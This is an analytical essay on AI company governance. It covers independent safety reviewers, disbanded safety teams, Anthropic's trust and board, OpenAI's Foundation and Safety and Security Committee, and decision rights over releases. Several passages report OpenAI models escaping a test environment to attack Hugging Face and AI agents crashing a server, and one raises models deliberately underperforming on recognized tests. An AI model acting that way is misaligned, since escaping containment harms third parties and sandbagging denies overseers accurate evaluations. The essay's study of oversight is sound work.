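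The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements and make every decision to waive one. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A program manager who wanted to skip a requirement would need approval from someone who gained nothing from launching on time. NASA set up such an authority under its chief engineer and later divided the role among engineering, safety, and health and medicine.

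The shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing another crew before it retired in 2011. This is weak evidence about whether the authority worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights was about two in three. NASA also redesigned parts of the tank and began inspecting the shuttle in orbit.

AI companies lack several things that support independent reviewers at banks and NASA. Banks have decades of data on defaults and market losses, so a risk officer can show that a trader's estimate is wrong. No such record exists for the severe harms that AI companies try to prevent. Bank supervisors also inspect risk functions, and the Federal Reserve requires the chief risk officer of a large bank to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The state AI laws in California and New York don't require companies to separate reviewers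 from product teams. NASA's reviewers had written requirements to enforce, for hardware that changed slowly. An AI company may change a model, its tests and its thresholds within months, which leaves less for a reviewer to enforce.

Recruiting reviewers with the right expertise is also difficult. A bank can hire a risk officer from another bank, but many of the people who can judge whether a frontier model is hiding an ability also build such models, and may prefer to keep building them. An AI company could copy everything in the bank index, from the title to the salary, and still appoint a senior executive who lacks the expertise to choose the right tests.

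The NASA recommendation is easier to copy because it needs fewer experts. Funding for the review comes from outside the product budget, and someone with no launch deadline decides on exceptions to the company's rules.

### Teams that companies closed or broke up

Since 2023, several companies have closed or broken up teams working on AI ethics and safety. The best-known cases are these:

| Team | When it ended | Where the people or work went |
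|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | March 2023 | Microsoft laid off the remaining members, after moving most of the team elsewhere in 2022 |
| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | Mostly to the generative AI product team, with some to AI infrastructure |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | May 2024 | Other research teams |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Economic research to the chief economist, and other staff to other teams |
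| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | February 2026 | Other roles in the company |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | July 2026, disputed | Separate leads for each subject within existing teams |

The loss of these teams matters in different ways because they did different jobs. Superalignment did research, while AGI Readiness advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. Preparedness was the closest to a review team because it assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

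Microsoft laid off a team that helped designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles to products. Schiffer and Newton (2023), in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, reported that the team had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganization in October 2022. In a recording of the meeting announcing the reorganization, an executive said that senior leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes company-wide rules, and said it had added people to work on responsible AI there and in product teams.

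Meta said it broke up its responsible-AI team to bring the staff closer to the development of its main products, and that they would continue to support responsible-AI work across the company. The move may well have helped them influence design, but it also put most of them in the organization whose models they might need to criticize.

OpenAI has changed its arrangements most often. In 2023 it replaced its trust and safety division with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems was to handle the safe deployment of models, Superalignment AI more intelligent than humans, and Preparedness safety assessments. Superalignment lasted less than a year. Both of its leaders resigned in May 2024, and one of them, Jan Leike, said the company had put products ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized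 ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply across its research.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that by August about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety there remained (Fortune, 2024). He thought people were giving up individually, without coordinating. OpenAI's AGI Readiness team closed that October, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left to work outside the industry with more freedom to publish. He said the new chief economist would take over some of the work but did not specify where the other staff would go (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and confirmed that its members had moved to other roles (Ropek, 2026). The team's former leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and resigned five months later, according to Gizmodo.

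### The dispute over Preparedness

In July 2026, OpenAI's safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Zeff, who first reported the change in *Wired*, quotes a memo in which Chen said that faster training and shorter release cycles had created bigger coordination problems around safety than ever. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

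The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. Weeks earlier, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The newspaper said OpenAI divided the team's work among senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological risks and for cybersecurity. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

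OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. A spokesperson told Constantin that the company has strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all report to Jain. The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report.

Both sides agree that different people lead the work on different risks, but they disagree largely about whether that arrangement still counts as a team. Constantin argued that no single team now has the whole picture. OpenAI could answer that Jain does. Whether OpenAI has kept the most important function of a central team depends on whether one person has the time and authority to look for problems that affect all three areas, such as a model that deliberately performs badly when it recognizes a test.

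The change earlier in July may matter more for independence. Preparedness was already part of Safety Systems, so its work would have come under Glaese whether or not the team continued. One vice president, responsible for both groups, can now settle a disagreement between researchers who want to continue and safety staff who want more tests. Glaese would also be an awkward choice for the separate monitoring role in the EU code, though OpenAI could give it to someone else.

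### Do the companies' reasons hold up?

Integration is the most common reason given for closing a central team. It is a good reason to put safety staff near the people building products, but a weaker reason to close the central team, because a company can have both. Integration also doesn't explain Microsoft's decision well, since the team it closed had worked directly with product designers, while the office it kept writes rules for the whole company.

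Chen's argument about speed is also only partly convincing. Faster releases do make it harder for separate teams to coordinate, but they also make independence more valuable, because product teams have more deadlines to meet and reviewers have less time to object. OpenAI could have kept a separate reporting line and dealt with coordination by giving reviewers access to models earlier in training.

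Another explanation is ordinary corporate change. OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing, and its chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer announced their departures in the same week of August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). One of Axios' sources called the departures an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Companies constantly reorganize sales and engineering teams, and journalists are much more likely to report that a safety team has closed than that it has added ten people. Some teams also closed after their own leaders decided to leave.

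This explanation makes the closures less sinister, but they were still harmful. A sales team can still count its sales after two reorganizations in two years. Reviewers, however, depend on knowing which engineer will give a straight answer, and the interviews by Ali and colleagues suggest that reorganizations destroy this knowledge. Safety leadership at OpenAI also turned over quickly. Axios lists Heidecke, Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, among those who left within weeks of one another.

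No public evidence shows that any of these closures made a particular product more dangerous. The Hugging Face attack came before the reported breakup of Preparedness, so the breakup can't have caused it. The closures do show that the teams had no protection against managers moving or dissolving them in an ordinary reorganization. Reviewers who know this have a reason to be careful about whom they annoy.

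To protect its reviewers, a company could require board approval before anyone closes the central review team, replaces its head or cuts its budget by more than, say, 10%. It could also require managers to name, before the change, who will take over each test and unfinished investigation. The company could still reorganize, but someone would have to explain the changes to people who don't run the product.

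### Signs that separation exists only on paper

An outsider or a new director can look for several warning signs. Each can have an innocent explanation, so several together should cause more concern than one alone.

- Safety and product development have separate leaders, but both report to an executive whose bonus depends on releases.
- The review shrinks when the launch moves forward, and the launch stays where it is when testing runs late.
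- Reviewers have a budget on the organization chart but must ask the research team for computing power each time they want to run a test.
- Product managers rate the reviewers' performance or decide who gets promoted.
- The product team chooses the tests and sends reviewers a summary, and nobody else reruns any of them.
- Reviewers test an older version of the model, with no check on whether the changes since then matter.
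- The company requires a review but assigns nobody qualified to do it. Deng and colleagues describe this in regulated fields such as finance and healthcare, where organizations made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided the necessary support or expertise.
- One person is the whole function. Bakalar was reportedly OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*, and left after less than a year.
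- The head of the function is an interim appointment for many months, or the function has had three different managers in two years.
- Nobody can name a release that reviewers changed in the past year. The builders may simply have done excellent work, but a director should then ask to see the most serious problem that reviewers found, and what the product team did about it.

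## Choosing members who can disagree with management

When a reviewer finds a serious fault three weeks before a launch, a committee still has to decide what to do about it. The chief executive will probably tell its members, in good faith, that the company can manage the fault and should launch on time. Whether they can refuse depends partly on their character, but also on who can remove them, what they stand to lose, and whether they understand the evidence well enough to argue.

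### What makes it easier to say no

The power to remove members matters more than the power to appoint them. A chief executive who appoints people he expects to agree with him may misjudge one of them, but if he can also dismiss members, he can remove that person when they disagree. The person who holds both powers should therefore not be responsible for shipping products.

A short term can work like a threat of removal, because a member who needs reappointment every year has a reason to please whoever grants it. Members of the Federal Reserve Board serve terms of up to 14 years, partly to free them from that worry. Long terms have a drawback in AI, though, since a member who understood the models of 2023 may be badly out of date by 2027. A single term of about five years, with no renewal, would be a reasonable compromise.

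Owning shares is the most obvious financial interest, but a member may also run a company that buys the developer's models or hope to work for the developer later. The developer can pay members a fixed fee, bar them from owning its shares, and make them wait a year or two before joining its staff. But strict rules shrink the pool of candidates, since many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, own shares in one or take research money from one. Not every member needs that expertise, but at least one needs to be able to tell whether management has interpreted a test result correctly, and others need to know about drug trials, national security or child psychology.

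Members' lack of time is easier to fix. A director who gives the committee two days a month might receive 300 pages on the Friday before a meeting, all written by people who want her approval. An analyst who works only for the committee could read the raw results and tell her which ten pages to worry about. A few such analysts would cost very little compared with training a frontier model.

### How Anthropic's trust chooses its members

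The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) influences Anthropic mainly by choosing directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", which, unlike an ordinary family trust, is managed for a purpose rather than for particular people. It has seats for five trustees, who could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors. The number they could elect was to rise to three as time passed or the company raised more money.

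The board has since grown to seven. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its newest director, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, had given the trust's appointees a majority.

Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit. Zinner takes these rules from the final prospectus that Anthropic gave investors when it listed its shares. The rules protect trustees fairly well from management but not from one another, since a majority that wants to avoid conflict can decline to renew a difficult colleague.

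A group that picks its own successors also depends heavily on its first members. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. He called the selection "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but they can go to work for the company. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that he went easy on Anthropic as a trustee, but the next trustee to disagree with the chief executive may wonder whether she is arguing with a future employer. A waiting period before trustees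 could join the company would remove that doubt with few drawbacks.

Four trustees remained in October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organization.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October.

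When Anthropic introduced the trust, it listed AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise, but none of these four became known for work in that field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. He has a point, although the trustees' main job is to judge people, which this group has a lot of experience doing. A central banker also has experience making unpopular decisions under pressure.

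The shortage of technical expertise would matter less if the directors made up for it. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reports that the members of the board's safety and risk committee in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official and former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. Narasimhan's drug-industry background is relevant because a drug company must show regulators that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. But neither man is a machine-learning researcher, so they would need someone else's help to challenge a claim by Anthropic's staff that a model had passed its tests because it was safe, and not because it recognized the tests.

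### Counting votes on the October 2026 board

A body can have the right to elect a majority of directors without having elected a majority of the current board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, uses Anthropic's certificate of incorporation (its charter) to work out who had elected each director as of early October. The last column of the table shows how the listing changed this.

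| Directors in October 2026 | Who elected them then | Who fills the seats after the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (chief executive) and Daniela Amodei (president) | Common shareholders | All voting shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes |
| Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital | Preferred shareholders, who are mostly early investors | The same general vote |
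| Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy | The LTBT | The LTBT, with an extra approval step for one seat |

The vacancy began when Jay Kreps resigned in May, so the trust's appointees had held an actual majority for only a few weeks. By October, the trust had left its fourth seat empty for about five months.

With six directors, the board could split three to three, for example if the trust's three appointees wanted to delay a new model and the other three wanted to release it. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. Dario Amodei would therefore have voted once as a director and again to break the tie.

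In this example the tie-break makes no difference, because a motion to delay needs a majority and would fail on a tie anyway. It matters when management needs the board's approval, for instance to sign a large contract. Three directors could normally block the contract, but a chief executive with a casting vote could approve it over their objections. A fourth trust appointee who sided with the other three would reverse the result in both cases.

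The trust's appointees do not have to vote together. Like the other directors, they owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and Hastings might well agree with Amodei more often than with Narasimhan. The example shows only how much one empty seat can matter when the appointees disagree with management.

The final prospectus, as Zinner describes it, confirms that the board has seven seats and that the trust elects four. The tie-break is less certain, because loops was describing Anthropic's charter from before the listing, and the new charter may have a different rule.

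### What the public offering changed

Anthropic closed its public offering on November 20, after selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). For the listing, it issued a single special share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. That share gives them 50.1% of the general vote, however many ordinary shares Anthropic sells later. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that if most of the remaining founders can't agree on how to use the special share, its votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders.

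The founders can now fill all three seats outside the trust's control. Before the listing, preferred shareholders elected one of the three. Several of Anthropic's largest investors have no vote on general matters, including Amazon and Google, which together held about 28% of the company's stock after the offering.

This protects the board from investors who want faster returns, which the trust is also partly meant to do. It does not make the board more independent of management, because two of the founders are the chief executive and the president.

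The trust's power over the board is also limited. One of its four seats belongs to a "designated" director. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, the board's nominating committee can refuse approval when the trust nominates someone for that seat or removes that director without alleging misconduct. If it does, the company's employees vote on the matter.

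Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to control nominations. It exempts companies with a controlling holder, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. An executive can therefore help challenge the trust's choice for the seat that gives trust appointees a majority. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

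Trustees answer only to one another, and a small group of them could become careless or come under the influence of a government or a rival. A vote by employees, many of whom joined because they worry about AI, is a sensible safeguard against that. But the vote also protects a popular chief executive from a trust that has good reasons to oppose him. Many employees own shares, and they may hear management's version of the dispute first.

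The balance will change when most of the founders have left and their special share is gone. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms, according to KSL. Longer terms should make it easier for a director to disagree with the chief executive. They could also slow a trust's efforts to replace several directors at once.

### What outsiders cannot check

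Before the offering, Anthropic had published little beyond the basic rules for trustees, such as their one-year terms and their election by existing trustees. On October 22, Theo Francis wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the trust operated under undisclosed provisions and could block important decisions. Bilanz published the article in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). The charter gives less support to the claim about blocking decisions. In it, loops found a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. After receiving notice, the trust would presumably rely on its directors to object.

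The trust agreement, which governs the trustees, was not public when loops wrote. Neither was a voting agreement to which the trust appears to be a party, and which might restrict the directors it can choose. The prospectus has since added some details, such as the notice that trustees must give the nominating committee before they appoint someone.

The most important remaining question is who can change or dissolve the trust. In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but did not say how large. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the current structure would take substantial agreement among several parties. That is reassuring, but an investor or regulator would need the exact thresholds to know how many people it would take to remove a trust that had become inconvenient. Anthropic could answer this question by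 publishing both agreements in full.

### The OpenAI Foundation's overlapping boards

The OpenAI Foundation has more direct power over its company than the LTBT has over Anthropic, because it can appoint and replace all of the company's directors. But nearly all of the Foundation's own directors also sit on the company's board. When the current structure took effect in October 2025, Sam Altman sat on both boards, and Zico Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not sit on the company's board.

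A director who sits on both the Foundation's board and the company's board would have to judge her own work. If the Foundation's board thought the company's board had handled a dangerous model badly, she would be voting on whether to replace herself. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, so her legal duties in the two roles should not conflict. But that rule can't give her an independent view of a decision she recently made.

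Overlap also helps because a director who sits on both boards hears about problems when the company's executives do, while a separate Foundation board might learn about them weeks later from a summary. But the tax scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Still, she thinks the final settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly giving out grants.

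To reduce the overlap between its two boards, OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware required it to have, within a year, at least one more director who sits only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, complained that OpenAI had not yet named one. OpenAI had instead added David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY to both boards. The coalition noted that both men run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website.

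The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano the same month. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who helped develop methods for training models on human feedback, and he was one of the LTBT's first trustees. Stokel-Walker reports that he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment appears to meet the requirement about a month before the deadline, and it addresses that part of the coalition's complaint.

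The observer's seat is a clever arrangement because it lets Christiano hear the company's directors discuss a model without making him responsible for the decision. Other companies could easily copy it. His presence does little to reduce the overlap between the two boards, though, since most Foundation directors still sit on both.

Even a director who sits only on the Foundation's board has an institutional interest in OpenAI's success. Not For Private Gain puts the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. The Foundation uses its wealth for charity, so a delay that hurt the company's value would leave it less to give away. This motive is more sympathetic than personal profit, but it could affect a director's judgment in much the same way. The LTBT avoids this problem because its stock has no economic value.

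### Who sits on the Safety and Security Committee, and who helps them

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, and Altman was one of its first members. He left in September 2024, when OpenAI made the SSC an independent oversight committee. Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members then were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

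On paper, the committee had a good mix of expertise. Kolter could question a test, Nakasone had led the National Security Agency and understood cyberattacks, and Seligman knew what a board could legally demand. Altman's departure from the committee also removed the most obvious conflict of interest, since he was the executive whose decisions it was supposed to check.

All the members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff who help it oversee the company. The coalition did find hires for grant-making and general operations. The Foundation had not yet appointed a chief executive. Under the restructuring agreements, the company must give the Foundation the resources and personnel it reasonably needs for its mission.

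This complaint comes from critics of OpenAI and rests on an absence of evidence. OpenAI doesn't have to announce every analyst it assigns to a committee, so the SSC may have help that outsiders can't see. Kolter also testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and met no pushback, which suggests its members can get results without a large visible staff.

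But the coalition is right about the amount of work. The committee oversees safety and security across a company that develops several models at once, and in the summer of 2026 this included the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Part-time directors can't do this properly unless someone reads for them. If those readers work for the company's safety team, the committee depends on the people it is supposed to check. The coalition wants OpenAI to publish specific figures for the committee's money, staff and access to technology. This is a modest request, and granting it would largely settle the dispute.

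### November 2023 as a test of legal power

Altman's dismissal tested whether directors with full legal authority could use it against a popular chief executive. On November 17, 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Altman and Brockman held the other two seats.

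The three outsiders were in a strong position by the criteria at the start of this section. They did not work for Altman, and the company's investors could not vote them out. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

The board lost its practical power over a weekend. The directors gave no examples of Altman's alleged lack of candor and told staff who asked for them very little. Brockman quit in protest. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and then to anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, signed it too.

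Employees also had money at stake. They had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. When he returned, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while D'Angelo stayed.

The directors gave way, though no court or shareholder vote had overruled them, because they might otherwise have been left in control of a company with no staff to carry out their mission. Stokel-Walker takes the episode as a sign that oversight mechanisms may be weaker than they look. Toner and McCauley went further, arguing in *The Economist* in May 2024 that companies' self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit and that governments need to regulate them.

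On another reading, the way the directors acted was more to blame. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the independent review, the board acted within its discretion but moved quickly, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI also said that his conduct did not require his removal. The company never published the full report and had an interest in moving on with Altman in charge, so its summary deserves some caution.

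Altman's supporters could add that the revolt was a useful check, because four people had made an enormous decision without explaining it, and most of those who knew the company best thought it was wrong. This argument is weaker because the employees had a share sale to protect and signed without knowing the board's reasons.

The directors probably lost so quickly largely because they had prepared poorly. They could have assembled their evidence, secured a successor who would stay, and prepared a full explanation for staff. Some of the 700 might then have hesitated, but the share sale and Microsoft's offer would still have given them strong reasons to side with Altman.

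Holding back a model for three weeks would be a much easier test, because employees would lose less and few would resign over it. The events of 2023 are therefore better evidence about dismissing a chief executive than about delaying a release. They still matter for members who expect to disagree with management repeatedly, because if a chief executive ignores their objections, dismissal may be the only threat they have left.

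OpenAI's experience also casts doubt on the employee vote at Anthropic. OpenAI's staff could influence the choice of directors only by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees may have a formal vote on one of the trust's four seats, but if they are as loyal to their founders as OpenAI's staff were to Altman, the nominating committee can expect to win that vote.

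## Deciding who can delay or stop a model

A committee that can only advise has to persuade the chief executive that a model isn't ready, however willing its members are to disagree. Requiring the committee's approval shifts the burden of persuasion to the chief executive.

### Seven decision rights

Every decision right has a drawback for the company, and managers can make most of them nearly useless without formally revoking them. This table lists the rights roughly from weakest to strongest.

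| Right | What it costs | How managers can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Staff time, and some risk of leaks | They send the report after the decision |
| To advise | A few days of review before each launch | They ask late, or ignore the advice without giving a reason |
| To require an answer | An executive's time, and a written record that could surface in a lawsuit | They reply only that they have "considered the risk" |
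| To delay | Lost revenue, and perhaps a lead over competitors | They wait out the delay without fixing anything |
| To veto | Users may never get a useful model | They call a new model an "update" that needs no review |
| To reverse a decision | Customers lose a model they have built products on | They release the model so widely that withdrawing it seems unthinkable |
| To halt training | Expensive chips sit idle and research stops | They call the next training run an "experiment" |

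Giving reviewers the right to require an answer imposes little burden for what it achieves. If they recommend waiting, the chief executive must reply in writing to each of their findings before the launch. She can still overrule them, but she has to sign her reasons, knowing that directors or a court might read them after an accident. Some executives will discover that they don't have a good reason. Others will have a lawyer draft a short, guarded reply, so the rule should also require the executive to state what evidence would have changed her mind.

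A company that lets a committee delay a model also needs a rule about what happens during the delay. If the committee can hold a model for 15 working days and the product team does nothing, the model will be unchanged on day 16 and the committee will have no power to delay it further. The company can avoid this by starting the 15-day count only when the team delivers a fix or new test results.

A company can reverse a release only if it runs the model on its own computers. It can withdraw such a model within hours, although this will anger customers who depend on it. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't get them back from everyone who has downloaded them, so a committee has to be able to act before the release.

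A veto over releases also doesn't cover research or internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate safeguards for each of these and for external deployment. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came from models that OpenAI was testing internally, so blocking a release would not have prevented it. A committee responsible for that kind of danger needs the right to stop a test or a training run, and someone on duty who can carry out the order.

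### What happens if the committee says nothing

When a committee can't agree before a planned launch, the company has to delay the launch if it needs the committee's approval. If the committee only has a veto, the company can go ahead unless enough members object in time.

Requiring a committee's approval causes more delay, because a committee with a full calendar will hold up harmless products too. A veto causes less delay, but it won't stop a launch if members hear about it too late or split evenly. A company could require approval before it releases a new frontier model or publishes any model's weights, and give the committee a veto over smaller changes.

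### OpenAI's chain of decisions

At OpenAI, the group that examines the evidence most closely has one of the weakest rights, the right to make recommendations. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, staff first send the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) a report on what a model can do. The SAG can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a capability threshold, or ask for deeper research. If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG reads a second report, on the safeguards, and recommends deployment, further evaluation, or changes to the safeguards or the conditions of the release.

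None of these recommendations binds the chief executive. OpenAI specifies that the SAG can't "filibuster", so leadership can decide without the group's participation. The rule sensibly prevents a committee of busy people from stopping a launch by failing to meet, but a deadline would be better. If the SAG had ten working days to reach a finding, it couldn't stall, and leadership would have to hear from it before deciding.

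Leadership also appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. But the group itself decides which models the framework covers and approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm.

The chief executive or a designated alternate then decides whether to deploy the model and accepts any remaining risk on the company's behalf. The person who wants to deploy a model with High capability may therefore also decide whether its safeguards are good enough.

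The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The conditions are sensible, but the chief executive still makes the decision, and is probably under more pressure from that competitor than anyone else in the company.

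OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), made up of part-time directors, ranks above the chief executive. Under the April 2025 framework, the committee can see the company's processes, review decisions and demand reports, but only the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

### The 2025 agreements and how the SSC has used its power

The SSC's position became stronger in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure. They obtained 20 concessions, according to the coalition Not For Private Gain. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, and Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection. Under these agreements, the SSC oversees the safety and security of model development and deployment. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release.

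The states' involvement makes the Safety and Security Committee's power to delay or stop a model harder to remove. OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework whenever it likes, but weakening the committee would risk a dispute with two state attorneys general.

The limits of this power are less clear because OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a "safety and security" issue. Suppose an update makes a chatbot more flattering, and some lonely users start to depend on it. The company could plausibly call this a safety issue or a product design issue, and the SSC's authority would depend on which it chose. The coalition wants OpenAI to publish the relevant contract language and the board resolution that defines the committee's authority, and to confirm that the committee's rights would survive a stock market listing.

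As of September 2026, the Preparedness Framework didn't mention the SSC's power to stop a deployment, because OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025. An employee who checked the company's main safety rules during a dispute would not have learned that the committee could halt the release.

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is Zico Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit. He said the two formal requests for delay met no pushback. He also described many other occasions when the committee asked questions or requested more data before a final review, which ended up delaying the model too.

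Court testimony is stronger evidence than a company's blog post, although Kolter was describing his own committee. The public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what changed during them. A two-day delay to finish a report would fit his description as well as a two-month delay to rebuild safeguards. The lack of pushback might mean executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept.

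Some delays began with a question. A request for data normally has little force, but executives take it more seriously when the person asking can stop the launch. Kolter's reference to a "final review" suggests that the committee examines at least some models before release, which is closer to an approval requirement than the framework's wording implies.

There is much less evidence about the committee's role in stopping training or testing. OpenAI slowed its model development in August 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it attributed this to the Hugging Face attack and early signs that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capability. It paused some training and evaluation, and restarted its largest training run on August 28. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the SSC had any part in the decisions that led to the attack, including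 the decision to resume cyber evaluations on July 7, three days after AI agents crashed an internal server.

In practice, the framework relies on the chief executive to halt development at the Critical threshold and to decide when it can resume, unless the SSC or the board steps in.

### Anthropic's chain of decisions

Anthropic gives the main decision to two people. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff write a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July, was still current on December 2, according to Anthropic (2026).

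After colleagues criticize the draft, it goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. Together they make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting training or deployment plans. They then send the report, their decision and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

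For most Risk Reports, the policy gives the board and the trust only the right to be informed after the decision. The board keeps its ordinary legal power to instruct or dismiss the chief executive, and the trust can replace the directors it elected. Using either power would usually take longer than blocking a launch.

The RSO's duties include approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, which comes close to a veto. This is a stronger right than OpenAI's SAG has, but it belongs to one employee. The policy gives the RSO no fixed term and no special protection from dismissal for refusing an approval, and it has no rule for resolving disagreements between the RSO and the chief executive.

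The two-person rule has an exception. Anthropic might conclude that the industry's models are very dangerous but want to release its own because competitors' models would create much of the same danger anyway. The policy calls this reasoning a marginal risk analysis. If it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, and silence from either counts as a refusal.

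Anthropic chose this exception well, because a company in a race badly wants to believe that "someone else will do it anyway." But the RSO makes the judgment calls in interpreting the policy, so the two people who would lose sole control of the decision can influence whether the exception applies. They could also avoid it by concluding that the absolute risk is low.

The policy's rule for redactions handles a similar problem better. If a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must commission an outside review. The chief executive, the RSO, the board and the LTBT can each decide that the redactions require one. Anthropic could apply the same rule to marginal risk, so that the LTBT could decide for itself that a report needs its approval.

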